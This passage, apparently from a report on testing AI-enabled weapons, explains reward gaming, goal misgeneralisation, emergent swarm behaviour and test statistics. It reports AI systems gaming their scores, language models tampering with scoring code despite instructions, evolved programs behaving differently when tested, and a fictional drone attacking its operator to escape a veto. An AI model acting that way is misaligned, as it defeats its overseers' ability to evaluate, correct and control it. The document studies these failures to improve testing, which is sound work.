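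Developers can also correct the confidence scores by comparing them with the network's results on labelled pictures and rescaling them until a score of 0.8 means the network is right 80 per cent of the time. The method takes little effort and is well understood, but the pictures have to come from the conditions in which the weapon will fly. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* calls recalibration difficult without labelled pictures from the new conditions. The National Academies see promise in conformal inference, which replaces a single label with a set of possible ones, such as "launcher or lorry", and guarantees how often the set will include the right answer. It doesn't assume that the data follow a particular pattern, but the usual guarantee holds only if new pictures come from the same mixture of conditions as the ones used to set it up.

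Calibrated scores are not necessarily useful. A network that gave each of the 200 vehicles a 0.5 per cent chance of being the launcher would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone find it.

The remaining option is for the weapon not to attack when the image is unfamiliar. Shaya proposes a simple version for radar. The angle from which the aircraft took an image is known, so software can compare it with the angles in the library for each type of vehicle and pass the image to an analyst if the gap is too large. Engineers can read and check such a rule without understanding the network. However, Shaya did not test it, and it covers only differences that someone thought to measure, so it would not flag a combine harvester seen from a familiar angle. Detecting unfamiliar objects in general is much harder, and *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the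 field, still lists it as a task for future research.

A weapon that declines to strike when it is unsure will let more real targets go. Raising the confidence threshold might reduce false alarms from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but also reduce detection from 95 per cent to 60 per cent. A flagged vehicle would then be the launcher about 75 per cent of the time, but the weapon would fail to detect four launchers in ten. If it has lost its radio link, it cannot send the picture to an analyst, so it has to fly on, return or crash somewhere harmless, and a cruise missile normally cannot return. Matviyuk's company leaves the final strike to an operator to avoid hitting civilians, which works only while the operator can see the picture.

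How readily a weapon should refuse to strike when it is unsure depends on the target. A launcher about to fire on a city may kill more people than a mistaken strike on a lorry would, so a commander might reasonably accept a lower confidence threshold for attacking it than for attacking a parked fuel truck. To make that choice, she needs the detection and false-alarm rates for that day's weather, terrain and angle of approach. The National Academies wrote in 2023 that no existing theory could reliably predict how a trained model would perform in a new environment, so she will not have those rates unless someone has tested the weapon in similar conditions.

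## How training and interaction produce behaviour nobody designed

Recognition software only labels what a sensor detects. A policy determines what the system does next, and training selects that policy from an enormous number of possible ones because its actions earned a high score. If the score differs from what the designers want, training will favour behaviour that exploits the difference. Even without training, machines that each work properly can interact to produce behaviour that none of their makers specified.

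### A score that pays for the wrong thing

Suppose a robot cart is learning to drive a course. It gets 10 points for finishing, which ends the run, and 1 point for every step it spends near a marker that its designers placed to guide it along the right road. A run lasts at most 100 steps. The marker is 5 steps from the start and 15 from the finish.

drive straight to the finish: 10 + at most 20 = at most 30 points

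circle the marker until time runs out: 100 − 5 = 95 points

Training can produce behaviour that exploits a loophole without the software having to recognise it. At first the cart moves more or less at random, and in some runs it lingers by the marker. Those runs score higher, so training makes lingering more likely, until the cart circles the marker and never finishes. The designers' chart then shows a score more than three times as high as the cart could earn by finishing as intended.

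Raising the prize for finishing to 80 points makes the best policy finish, but only on step 100. The cart circles for 80 steps, leaves just in time to collect the prize, and scores 160 points, while a cart that drives straight to the finish gets at most 100.

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe training a policy on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around it. They had assumed that the points would reflect how well the boat raced. Instead, the policy learned to circle in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the policy still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

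Fixing a flaw in a scoring rule can create a new loophole. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who "breed" software by keeping the highest-scoring versions and varying them. One researcher, Krcah, wanted simulated creatures that could jump, and scored them on how high their centre of gravity rose. Some grew into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them on how far their lowest block got from the ground, and some scores rose nearly tenfold. The new creatures were long poles with a heavy head, which fell over and swung their foot into the air.

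The collection contains 32 such stories, chosen from 90 submissions, so it shows how varied the surprises are but not how often they happen. Lehman and colleagues also warn that many can look obvious in hindsight.

In the DeepMind article *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that meets the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. They see no objective way to separate it from welcome inventions such as AlphaGo's surprising moves, since in both cases the software has found an unexpected way to meet its objective. They also point out that a weak training method may miss an intricate loophole that a strong one finds. For example, a cart might drive to the finish after an afternoon of training but circle instead after a week.

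*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* explains why it is so hard to write an approximate score that is safe to maximise. A policy's average score is calculated by multiplying the number of times it takes each action in each situation by the points for doing so, then adding up the results. The designers' real wishes amount to the same calculation with different points. The paper proves that if policies can mix their actions in any proportion, some change in behaviour will raise the score while lowering the total that reflects the designers' wishes. The only exceptions are when one of the totals is the same for every policy or, trivially, when both totals rank all policies identically. The proof does not show that training will find this change.

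The paper also shows that if the list of possible policies is finite, an imperfect but harmless score always exists. If the cart could only drive straight to the finish or stand still at the start, the designers' score would rank the two correctly, but it fails once the cart can also circle.

### Flaws in the simulator

A well-chosen score can also produce bad behaviour if the simulator's physics is wrong. Lehman and colleagues report that in 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft on a carrier's deck. The aircraft's hook catches a cable wound on two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. The score favoured a smooth stop with little strain on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot, as a navy would want.

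Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The simulator stored the braking force as a number with a maximum size, and anything above the maximum rolled over to zero, as a five-digit counter goes from 99,999 to 00,000. The software had found a way to brake so hard that it could have wrecked the aircraft on a real carrier, but the computed force came out as zero, which counted as no strain and earned a perfect score.

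Fixing one flaw may only expose another. William Punch and a group of physicists used software to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. It put all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' model had not ruled out. After they patched the model, the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that such cases are relevant to the real world, even though physics has no bugs. They say the underlying problem is a false assumption that the software can exploit, and designers make false assumptions about real systems too. Their example is a traffic-planning system whose designers assume that the road network's own software has no security holes.

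A missile that learned a trick that works only in the simulator would probably miss in the first flight that relied on it. The miss would be expensive, but engineers would at least see that something was wrong.

### The right score and the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes unwanted behaviour that arose even though the score was correct and the simulator worked. The researchers trained a policy on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. In training, the coin was always at the far right.

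The policy learned to play well. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places, and the character generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same points in every training level, so nothing in training favoured the first over the second. The link between the coin and the end of the level was a coincidence of the same kind as the sand under the launcher trucks, although this software also acts on the coincidence.

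Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that in new conditions the policy keeps its skills but uses them for a different goal. They think it may be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a policy that still steers well can reach places that one that steers badly never would. Observers infer the "goal" from behaviour, so the researchers had to run further experiments to check that the character was not heading for the wall at the end of the level, which would have looked the same.

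A policy can also confuse two visible features. In another of their experiments, the policy learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. The designers might have meant the goal to be either "the line" or "the yellow thing", and the training mazes fitted both.

Variety in training helps, but the amount needed depends on the task. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) later repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coin over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the policy to find it anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained a policy to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, it kept using the corner as a guide until they spread the cheese over quite a large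 area.

Another follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), reports a method that corrects the failure. After normal training, the policy keeps learning in levels where the coin has moved, without receiving a score there. Developers could use this method between missions if they had recordings of the new conditions and time to repeat their tests, but it would not help a frozen policy in flight.

These experiments differ in what would bring the fault to light.

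| Experiment | Score | Simulator | When the fault shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat circling in the lagoon | Wrong | Sound | In any run, if someone watches the boat as well as the score |
| Aircraft braked by an overflow | Sound | Wrong | In the first trial outside the simulator |
| Character running past the coin | Sound | Sound | Only after someone moves the coin |

The coin case should worry a weapon tester most, because any number of successful trials in the usual conditions would look like proof that the policy had learned the right thing. The categories overlap. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task's specification, so they could also call the coin case a badly specified task.

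Selection for a score can produce behaviour that looks like deceit. Charles Ofria, one of the contributors to Lehman and colleagues' collection, wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He timed each mutant in a separate test area and deleted any that copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway. The test area always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. These organisms survived the test and then copied quickly outside it. Ofria's deletions had removed the fast organisms that kept copying during the test and left the ones that stopped, so none needed to know it was being tested. Developers who keep adjusting a policy until it passes the same fixed trials similarly risk selecting one that behaves as intended only in those trials.

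### Recent models still exploit their scoring

Many of these experiments are old, but recent tests of language models suggest that more capable software can still behave in ways its designers did not intend. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that models from several developers exploited bugs in METR's scoring code or tampered with a task's set-up instead of doing the task. When METR asked the models about such tactics, their answers showed that they recognised that users would not want them used. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, a separate set of small tests, found similar behaviour. OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring most in those tests, often after being told not to.

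A year later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same tools. The cheating spoiled METR's estimate of the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 if it counted them as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but it had little reason to exaggerate this finding, and it also acknowledges cases of cheating in its own documentation, as Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

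These results have little direct bearing on missiles. A language model working on a software task can read its instructions and sometimes the code that scores it, but a homing policy receives sensor readings and has no access to a scorer, so it cannot search one for bugs. The tests do show that capability alone has not solved the problem, which is what Krakovna and colleagues predicted in 2020.

### The drone that never attacked its operator

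The best-known story of a weapon raising its score in a way its designers did not intend is fictional. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it in 2023 at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London. In the story, a drone was assigned to destroy air defence missiles, and an operator made the final decision on each strike. Training had reinforced destroying missiles as the preferred outcome, so when the operator refused permission, the drone attacked the operator. After its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

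Hamilton presented this as a simulated test. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report 'Anecdotal'* (2023) reports that the Air Force denied running any such simulation, and that Hamilton said he "misspoke" about a thought experiment. He added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023), the thought experiment came from outside the military. The fact-checkers could not find out where, and had no means of verifying what simulations the Air Force had run. The story is therefore evidence only of what one officer thought could happen.

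The story of the drone that attacks its operator is a coherent illustration of a badly written score, but its retellings leave out conditions it needs. A policy could learn to attack its operator only if the simulator let a strike destroy the operator and lifted the veto when that happened. If the simulated veto were just a signal with no source, the policy would have nothing to attack. The drone would also have to hit the operator by chance during training, or there would be no high score to reinforce.

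Even after the correction, critics of autonomous weapons said the story showed the need for new law. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, replied that the drone in the story was under human control, since an operator could stop each attack. His main argument is that such a discovery would make the test a success, because developers test weapons to find unwanted behaviour. If every discovery brings calls to cancel the project, he argues, developers will hide what they find. His example is six F-22 fighters that lost their navigation and fuel systems and part of their communications as they crossed the International Date Line in 2007. He suggests that a manufacturer that feared publicity might have kept the jets away from the line instead of fixing the software.

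Wood is right that it is better to find a fault in a simulator than in a war. His argument is weaker for faults like the one in CoinRun, which testers find only if they think to change the right condition.

### Weapons that work only in numbers

Machines can also surprise their makers without any training or score. Suppose two delivery drones share two landing pads, A and B. Once a second, each drone checks where the other is heading and switches pads if both are heading for the same one. Both set off for A. A second later both switch to B, then both switch back, and they keep switching until their batteries run low. Each drone passes any test on its own, because the fault appears only when two drones check at the same moment. A programmer who knows about the fault can fix it by giving one drone priority.

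Some military writers want to use such group effects on purpose. *Forged at the Edge of Chaos*, a 2022 article by US Air Force officers Byrnes and Olson, divides weapons into two kinds. In a direct function weapon, such as an ordinary missile, designers put all the necessary logic into the device or the aircraft that carries it. An emergent function weapon does its job only through the combined behaviour of many devices, none of which contains a description of that job.

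They use ants to explain why numbers matter. Four ants in a tank wander about with little contact, but somewhere on the way to 40 or 400 they begin to organise themselves. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of ants:

4 ants: 4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6 pairs

400 ants: 400 × 399 ÷ 2 = 79,800 pairs

The article's most practical example is a field of thousands of small sensors spread over a battlefield, each moving towards traces of engine exhaust. The sensors gather where the vehicles are, so their density maps the vehicles' positions, although no individual sensor makes a map. A passing aircraft collects their signals to determine where to look more closely. The article opens with a much more lurid scene, also fictional, in which a swarm of robotic insects kills the crew of a warship.

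Byrnes and Olson acknowledge that designers would have to search simulations for rare combinations of settings that make the group behave usefully. Even a successful design might fail in some surroundings and need adjusting throughout its life, possibly in combat. They expect most weapons to remain direct function, since an air force has little reason to replace a bomb that works.

They also expect the search for such designs to rely on methods such as artificial evolution and reinforcement learning. Designers would then select a swarm for its score, and every problem of the cart and the boat would apply to the whole group. If gathering tightly earned the sensors a high score, they might gather around one another.

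### The Golden Horde tests

The US Air Force's Golden Horde programme has tested bombs that cooperate in flight. They were glide bombs called Small Diameter Bombs, with added radios, seekers and processors.

In the first test, on 15 December 2020, an F-16 dropped two bombs. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2021) reports that the bombs made contact with each other and their seekers detected a GPS jammer. Rules that a planner had loaded beforehand ranked two other targets above the jammer, and the bombs jointly selected those two. But someone had loaded the software incorrectly, so the new target locations never reached the bombs' navigation systems, and both bombs flew to a failsafe location instead.

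Janes' *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration* calls the test a partial success and, unlike AFRL, places the fault in the passing of target updates between the bombs. AFRL's account is more specific and comes from the people who had the data.

On AFRL's account, the bombs cooperated correctly and the error lay in a connection inside each one, so the failure was not emergent. A single bomb with the same software load would presumably have gone to the failsafe point too, because its navigation system would still have received no new target. The failsafe worked as its designers intended, although such a rule protects people only if the chosen location is empty.

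The team corrected the software and tested it in simulations that included the real hardware. AFRL reports that on 19 February 2021 four bombs identified a target that appeared during the flight, divided several targets among themselves and struck them at coordinated times. In the last test, on 25 May, two F-16s dropped six bombs. According to AFRL, a ground station redirected the group to a new target during the flight, and two bombs hit one location together.

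The successful flights were probably not emergent either. The bombs chose from an approved list of "plays", which AFRL compares to a quarterback's calls in American football. Each play is an established behaviour that the group can switch on under certain conditions. AFRL calls the weapons semi-autonomous because they are limited to these plays, and it mentions no trained model in its accounts. In Byrnes and Olson's terms, these are direct function weapons because each bomb carries written instructions for cooperating.

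Written plays can still combine in ways that nobody has tried. Six bombs and four targets allow 4^6, or 4,096, ways of assigning each bomb to a target, and a single flight tests only one. The three tests, which used twelve bombs in all, show that a small group can share targets under fixed rules, but they are too few to show how the rules work in unusual combinations. Before the third test, the Air Force had already cancelled the programme's planned flights with decoy missiles and begun turning to a simulation environment, the Colosseum, where it could try many more combinations.

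### How much room a missile has

None of the experiments on score gaming or goal misgeneralisation involved a munition, so applying their results to missiles requires inference. There are good reasons to expect few unexpected strategies from a single missile homing on a target that a person has chosen. It can do little except turn. Its purpose is also easy to state and check, since it either hits the assigned object or misses, whereas "race well" was loose enough to allow a boat to score without racing.

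Physics limits how far a strange policy could take it. Suppose a missile can accelerate sideways at 50 metres per second squared. In the last ten seconds of flight, it can move its point of impact by at most

½ × 50 × 10² = 2,500 metres

and in the last two seconds by 100. A policy with an odd preference could still hit the wrong building within that distance, but not the next town.

The frozen weights also help because the missile cannot learn after launch. Any unintended behaviour it has learned is already in the policy, where engineers can look for it by running millions of simulated flights. Developers can limit the policy further by letting it adjust only the settings of a conventional autopilot, as Gaudet did in one version of his.

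These reasons weaken as the software takes over more of the mission. A loitering munition that flies at 30 metres per second for 40 minutes covers 72 kilometres, and if it searches for its own target, it could choose anything along the way. Long flights through varied country also provide more of the coincidences that lead to goal misgeneralisation. If the ships in a set of training scenarios always lay beyond the last island, a policy for choosing routes might learn to fly past islands instead of towards ships. On a coast with a ferry port behind the last island, it could then navigate competently to the port.

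Training can also produce a policy that exploits the errors of the recognition software. Suppose a wildlife service trains a drone to survey a park, and scores it by the number of deer that its recognition software reports. The software reports six deer an hour over the meadows, all of them real, and fifteen an hour over a field of boulders, all of them rocks. Training will send the drone to the boulders because it scores higher there. The software's false-alarm rate might be only 2 per cent on pictures from the whole park, but it is much higher over the boulders, where the drone now spends its time. An armed drone with the same flaw would seek out the harmless objects that its software most often mistakes for targets.

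The wildlife service could instead count only real deer, since a simulator records their exact positions. Training would then no longer teach the drone to visit the boulders, provided the software mistakes simulated boulders for deer as often as it does real ones. Otherwise, the problem would lie in the simulator instead of the score.

A weapon that chooses targets sensibly on its own may choose badly when several weapons are choosing at the same time, especially if radio jamming leaves each with different information about what the others are doing. Human operators can add to the problem. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, argue that when an operator and a machine each run their own cycle of observing and deciding, a conflict between the operator's intent and the machine's goals can produce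 unpredictable responses. They illustrate this with an imaginary air traffic control system and offer a way to look for such conflicts, but they don't measure how often the conflicts occur.

A weapon's risk of unforeseen behaviour therefore depends on which decisions its software makes, and an update can change those. An army that adds learned target search to a drone it has used only for homing cannot rely on the drone's record from when a person chose its targets.

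## What a test record can and cannot show

Even a record from the right task has to be long to show high reliability. If an army fires 22 missiles of the same type and every one hits its assigned target, it can claim with 90 per cent confidence that the missile works at least 90 per cent of the time. To claim at least 99.9 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence, it would need 2,995 hits without a miss.

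### How many successes in a row

The calculation asks how easily a poor missile could pass by luck. If a missile's true reliability is R and the trials are independent, the chance that n trials all succeed is R^n. A missile that works 90 per cent of the time would get through 22 trials about 9.8 per cent of the time, and a worse one would do so less often. To claim reliability R with confidence C, testers need enough trials to keep the chance of such luck at or below 1 − C:

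R^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(R), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

Testers need 299 trials to show 99 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence, because ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) is 298.07. The last column below shows the missile cost if every trial were a live shot with an LRASM, an American anti-ship missile with a listed unit cost of $3.24 million.

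| Reliability claimed | Confidence | Trials without failure | Cost in missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 22 | $71 million |
| 99% | 95% | 299 | $969 million |
| 99.9% | 95% | 2,995 | $9.7 billion |

The listed cost is for the 2024 financial year and may be too low. In 2020 the US State Department approved a sale to Australia of up to 200 LRASMs for an estimated $990 million, or $4.95 million each, though that sum included related equipment. Supply also limits testing, since the first production lot contained 23 missiles and even the smallest test in the table would have used nearly all of them.

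The confidence figure means that a missile with a reliability of 99 per cent or less would have at least a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. It is not the probability that the missile is 99 per cent reliable.

The test can also reject a good missile. One with a true reliability of 99.9 per cent has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. Testers can allow for one failure, but they then need 473 trials to support a claim of 99 per cent reliability.

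Testers can also use the formula in reverse, to find the level of reliability a short record supports. At 90 per cent confidence, the single strike in Sweden's ALMA demonstration supports a claim of only 10 per cent reliability. Four successes would support 56 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. The search for one launcher among 200 vehicles required a false-alarm rate of about one in 4,000. To demonstrate that rate with 95 per cent confidence, testers would have to show the network 11,982 harmless vehicles without a false alarm. They could do this without launching anything, either by flying the seeker past real traffic, mounted under an aircraft, or by running recorded images through the network.

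### Trials have to resemble use

The formula holds only if the trials are independent and come from the conditions in which the army will use the weapon. Cheap trials are often not independent. A seeker that films one truck for ten seconds may record 300 frames, but the frames are nearly identical and count for little more than one trial. Similarly, if an aircraft carries the seeker past targets 299 times in ten days, and whether the seeker works depends entirely on the day's weather, the testers have only ten independent trials. At 95 per cent confidence, ten trials support a claim of 74 per cent reliability, compared with 99 per cent for 299 independent trials.

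Breaking the second condition can be worse, because the test may look perfect. Suppose a missile works 99.9 per cent of the time in clear air and 60 per cent of the time in fog, and the army tests it only in clear air. It has about a 74 per cent chance of passing all 299 trials. If three flights in ten meet fog during a war, its reliability is

0.7 × 0.999 + 0.3 × 0.6 ≈ 88 per cent

The army would expect at most one failure in a hundred but get twelve, and more trials in clear air would only make the army more confident in the wrong figure.

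If the testers knew how often the missile would meet fog, they could put the right amount of fog into the test. They usually won't know, according to *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that works for the Pentagon. The paper argues that sampling cannot solve the problem of testing autonomous systems because the distribution of conditions to sample from is likely to be unknown, "even in the absence of an adversary". An enemy that learned of the missile's weakness would make fog more common than the testers expected by moving its launchers in fog.

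### Twelve thousand combinations

Weather is only one of the conditions that matter. A modest list for a seeker that looks for vehicles might contain

5 viewing angles × 6 kinds of weather × 8 backgrounds × 10 types of object × 5 arrangements of decoys = 12,000 combinations

Firing one live shot in every test condition would cost about $39 billion at the price of the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile. A test of 299 shots could cover at most 2.5 per cent of those conditions.

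Testers can still learn something without trying every combination if they pick at random. If 120 or more of the 12,000 combinations always caused a failure, 299 random picks would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. A clean result therefore makes it unlikely that as many as 1 per cent of the combinations are bad. This holds no matter how erratically the network's behaviour varies from one combination to the next. But 119 combinations could still be bad, possibly including a school bus in low sun, and the result doesn't show which ones they are.

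Another method is to test every pair of conditions at least once: every background in every kind of weather, every object from every angle, and so on. That takes at least 80 trials, because there are 80 pairs of object and background alone. It would catch a seeker that fails on buses in snow, but could easily miss one that fails on buses in snow only when a decoy is nearby.

Engineers usually save trials by testing a few well-chosen points and estimating what happens between them. If a rocket motor gives the expected thrust at −40, 20 and 60 degrees, they have good reason to expect the same at 35. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), this reasoning is much weaker for machine learning, because small changes in the input can cause sudden large changes in the output. Standard test designs therefore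 tend to make a learned system look more predictable than it is.

Ordinary machines can also change behaviour suddenly, but engineers know where to expect many of these changes. The Department of Defense gives the example of an aircraft, whose behaviour can change rapidly near the speed of sound. Pilots and designers expect this from physics and test for it. With a network, testers usually have no theory to predict where sudden changes will occur, and there may be many, scattered through conditions that look ordinary.

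The department therefore wants testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately. Random or evenly spread trials suit the average, but for the worst case the department recommends using each result to choose the next test. If the score a seeker gives a bus rises as the sun gets lower, the testers try a still lower sun, then a dirtier bus.

Testers cannot put the results of such a search into the formula, because they did not pick the conditions at random. Ten failures found this way do not mean that the seeker often fails, and if testers find none, they may just have tried the wrong conditions.

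### What simulation adds

With a simulator, developers can run 2,995 approaches overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage in a live test, such as an attack beside a crowded market.

But the reliability they measure is reliability in the simulator. Suppose 100,000 simulated approaches produce 100 failures, a rate of 0.1 per cent. The programmers left out glare from wet roads, which occurs in 3 per cent of real approaches and makes half of those fail. The real failure rate is

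0.97 × 0.001 + 0.03 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 per cent

or sixteen times the simulated one. Another million simulated runs would pin down the 0.1 per cent more precisely and bring it no closer to 1.6.

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification fits the real task. A simulator needs both. Its programmers can verify that it calculates reflections as they intended, but to validate it someone has to compare its predictions with real flights. The Defense Science Board, quoted by the Department of Defense, suggested using simulation to explore thousands of cases, then running live tests to check that the real system behaves the same way in selected extreme cases.

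Hits and misses alone are a poor check on a simulator's reliability estimate. Suppose the simulator predicts 99 per cent reliability, and 20 live shots all hit. That would happen about 82 per cent of the time if the prediction were right, 36 per cent of the time if the true figure were 95 per cent, and 12 per cent of the time if it were 90 per cent, so 20 hits hardly distinguish these cases.

Measurements taken during a flight are far more informative than whether the missile hit. If the simulator predicts a confidence of 0.91 when the seeker first sees a truck at four kilometres, and the real seeker gives 0.74, the simulator has an error even if the missile hits. A few flights can supply hundreds of such comparisons, though not all of them are independent. The Tomahawk's engineers used flight data in this way to find errors in their scene-matching forecasts.

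It is harder to decide which other conditions a successful comparison applies to. A simulator that matches the seeker over farmland and desert may not match it over a town. The Department of Defense notes that live data usually cover only a small part of the conditions that matter, and that known methods cannot validate a simulator for conditions where there are no live data and the system's behaviour may change abruptly. A simulator may also leave out details that don't matter to people, such as a slight flicker in the camera, but that the network may respond to.

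For the same reason, a simulator that the Pentagon has already approved for conventional weapons will probably need to be validated again for learned ones. The Pentagon recommends running the weapon's actual software in the simulator at its real speed, because a simplified copy might not fail in the same way. It suggests moving in stages from a purely digital model to one with real hardware attached, then to prototypes, and using the more realistic stages to check the less realistic ones. In February 2025, however, it considered simulation not yet ready for testing artificial intelligence under realistic mission conditions.

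### When the network changes

A long test record loses much of its value when developers retrain the network. Suppose the old version labels 9,700 of 10,000 test pictures correctly and the new one labels 9,800 correctly. The developers may have corrected 250 of the old errors and introduced 150 new ones. If most of the new errors are on pictures of buses at dusk, the new version is worse for an army that operates near bus routes in the evening, despite its higher score.

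Testers who have kept the pictures from earlier tests can cheaply check for changes in a retrained network's behaviour by running them all through the new network. Rocket motors cannot be retested this way because they burn up in the test. Replaying recordings works less well for a steering policy, because a retrained policy might turn left where the old one turned right, and the recording does not show what its camera would have seen on the left. In that case, testers need a simulator or new flights.

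An army that updates its missiles' software often may never build up a useful test record. Suppose it fires ten missiles every three months, updates the software after each batch, and has no failures in four years. If all 160 shots had used the same software, they would support a claim of 98.6 per cent reliability at 90 per cent confidence. The ten shots with the current version support only 79 per cent. The full record supports a figure somewhere between the two, because the older shots are still evidence about the motor, the fuze and any other part that has not changed. How much they show about the new network depends on how similar it is to the old one, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that similarity.

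Repeated attempts also make a test easier to pass by luck. Suppose developers train 25 versions, none with a reliability above 85 per cent, and put each through the 22-shot test. A version with exactly that reliability has a 2.8 per cent chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 25 passes is

1 − (1 − 0.028)^25 ≈ 51 per cent

The successful version would have a perfect record and a claimed reliability of 90 per cent. Testers can guard against this by counting the discarded attempts, or by withholding some tests from the developers until the end.

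The Department of Defense asks for the network and the system around it to be retested after retraining, and says some updates may require the department to validate the data and the network again. It also warns that other changes can invalidate earlier test results. A new camera housing or a dirty lens changes the network's input even if every weight stays the same. An army therefore has to keep the test teams and equipment it would normally give up once a weapon enters service.

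### Why other weapons pass with few live shots

The LRASM entered service in 2018 after fewer than 299 test firings. Public accounts describe only a handful of flights against targets, and most expensive missiles have similar records. If militaries accept those weapons, it may seem unfair to require thousands of trials for a neural network.

Sparrow and colleagues describe a stronger precedent. The US military fields weapons containing explosives after analysis has put the chance of a catastrophic accident below one in a million, and in some cases one in ten million. Testing alone would require about three million trials without an accident to show even the one-in-a-million figure. The military instead accepts an argument that combines tests with physics, design rules and past experience, and regulators of aircraft and medical devices do much the same.

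Part of that argument comes from testing components. Suppose separate tests put the reliability of a motor at 99.5 per cent, the guidance at 99, the fuze at 99 and the warhead at 99.5. If they fail independently, the whole missile works

0.995 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.995 ≈ 97 per cent

of the time. Engineers can test thousands of fuzes on a bench for the price of a few missiles. A small number of complete flights then checks that the parts work together.

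Defenders of statistical testing can argue that random trials need no theory of how the weapon works, so 299 trials without a failure support the same claim about a network as about a motor, if the conditions are right. They might also note that a soldier choosing targets through binoculars has never passed 12,000 tests. The fair question for a commander is then whether the network does better than the soldier on the same cases, and answering it may take fewer trials than supporting an absolute claim of 99.9 per cent.

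Testers can't reasonably be expected to try everything, but much of the usual case for trusting a conventional missile after limited testing doesn't apply to a trained network. Engineers can use chemistry to predict how an explosive will behave between two tested temperatures, but they have no comparable theory for predicting how a network will respond to an image between two tested images. They also can't split a network into a part that recognises wheels and a part that recognises tubes, measure each on a bench, and multiply the results to estimate the reliability of the whole.

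A test record is also weaker evidence when every missile carries the same network. When an army tests 299 fuzes, it learns how much they vary, and a bad one usually fails alone. Copies of a frozen network all have the same weights, so testing 299 missiles tests one network 299 times, and only in the conditions of those tests. Sparrow and colleagues share Scharre's concern that such copies may all fail at once. A commander who fires ten missiles at a target in case some fail gains little if all ten misidentify it.

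The analogy works best when the learned part has a narrow task. If a person has marked a truck and the network only has to follow it for eight seconds, testers can cover the likely conditions fairly well. The analogy works least well for a drone that searches a district by itself.

### What the Pentagon asks of its testers

The guidebook offers advice on testing during development, and no law or order requires a programme to follow it. It holds that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many systems with artificial intelligence, and recommends that testers gather other kinds of evidence from the start. For instance, they should examine the training data for gaps, and contracts should give them access to it. Otherwise, a manufacturer that treats its training images as a trade secret could leave them testing a network without knowing what it was trained on.

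Testers should also find out what score the developers are trying to maximise. The Department of Defense gives the hypothetical example of a chemical alarm whose makers earn a bonus for detecting attacks. They would tend to produce an alarm that misses nothing but sounds so often that soldiers cannot use it. For systems trained by reinforcement learning, the department wants testers to look for policies that exploit the score, as the boat in the lagoon did.

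For emergent behaviour, the department recommends joining components a few at a time and testing after each step, so that engineers know which connection to examine if a problem appears. It also asks for money for "free-play" tests, in which people and machines act without a script, and for monitoring after the weapon enters service and starts interacting with other systems. Before the final round of realistic tests, reviewers should ask whether any emergent behaviour has appeared, in what conditions, and why. If the behaviour was harmful or is unexplained, the programme has to show how it will avoid it during those tests and stop it quickly if it returns.

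That last requirement suits a ground vehicle with a stop button better than a missile that has lost its radio link. The department also concedes that no ready-made measurement of emergence exists. Free play may reveal unexpected behaviour, but three days without any do not establish the probability that none remains.

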